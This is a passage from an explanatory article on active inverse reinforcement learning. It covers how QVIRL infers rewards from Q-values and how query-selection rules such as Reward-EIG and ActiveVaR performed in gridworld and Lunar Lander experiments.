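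$$R(s,a)=Q_R^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q_R^*(s',a')\big],$$

where the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Finding Q-values from a reward requires solving a planning problem, but finding the reward from Q-values takes one subtraction. The program trains the network to predict the demonstrations while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

Judging a policy requires knowing how the Q-values of different actions are correlated. Demonstrations reveal only the differences between Q-values in a state, because adding the same constant to every action's Q-value leaves the demonstrator's choices unchanged. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are perfectly correlated, the first action is always better by 1. If they are independent, it is worse 44% of the time. A learner that ignored a perfect correlation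 would therefore greatly overestimate how much it could still learn about which action is better.

In 8 by 8 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 five-step demonstrations for each of three learners. QVIRL did almost as well as the Markov chain sampler ValueWalk. AVRIL, the older method whose posterior was much too narrow, stopped improving after about 10 queries. QVIRL used the same query rule, so AVRIL's failure came from its posterior rather than the rule.

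They then moved to Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task that Trinh and colleagues also used. Eight numbers describe the state, including the craft's position, speed and angle, and there are four actions. Landing earns 100 points and crashing loses 100, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way. A score of 200 counts as solving the task, and an expert scores about 270.

The demonstrator was a program trained to play the game, acting with $\beta=3$. The learner started with one complete landing. For each query, it chose one of 100 states from the demonstrator's flights and received the next ten actions from that state. Over ten runs, learners using Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both performed substantially better than one that chose its queries at random.

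This shows that rules designed for small grids can be useful in a task with continuous states. It doesn't show whether a learner should measure entropy or loss, since both rules did well and random choice was the only other method tested. The source of the candidates may also have helped Reward-EIG. Every candidate was a state that a skilled pilot had reached, so the learner couldn't waste queries on places where no good policy would go, as Reward-EIG did in the grid with two starts.

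Bajgar and colleagues did not try PAC-EIG in Lunar Lander. QVIRL supplies the Q-values that the rule needs, but a continuous task has infinitely many states to classify, so a designer would have to choose a limited set. The theorem doesn't help, because its bound grows with the square of the number of states. The threshold would also need care, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used for this task, a designer who accepted a total loss of 10 points would have to count any decision that loses 0.1 points as wrong.
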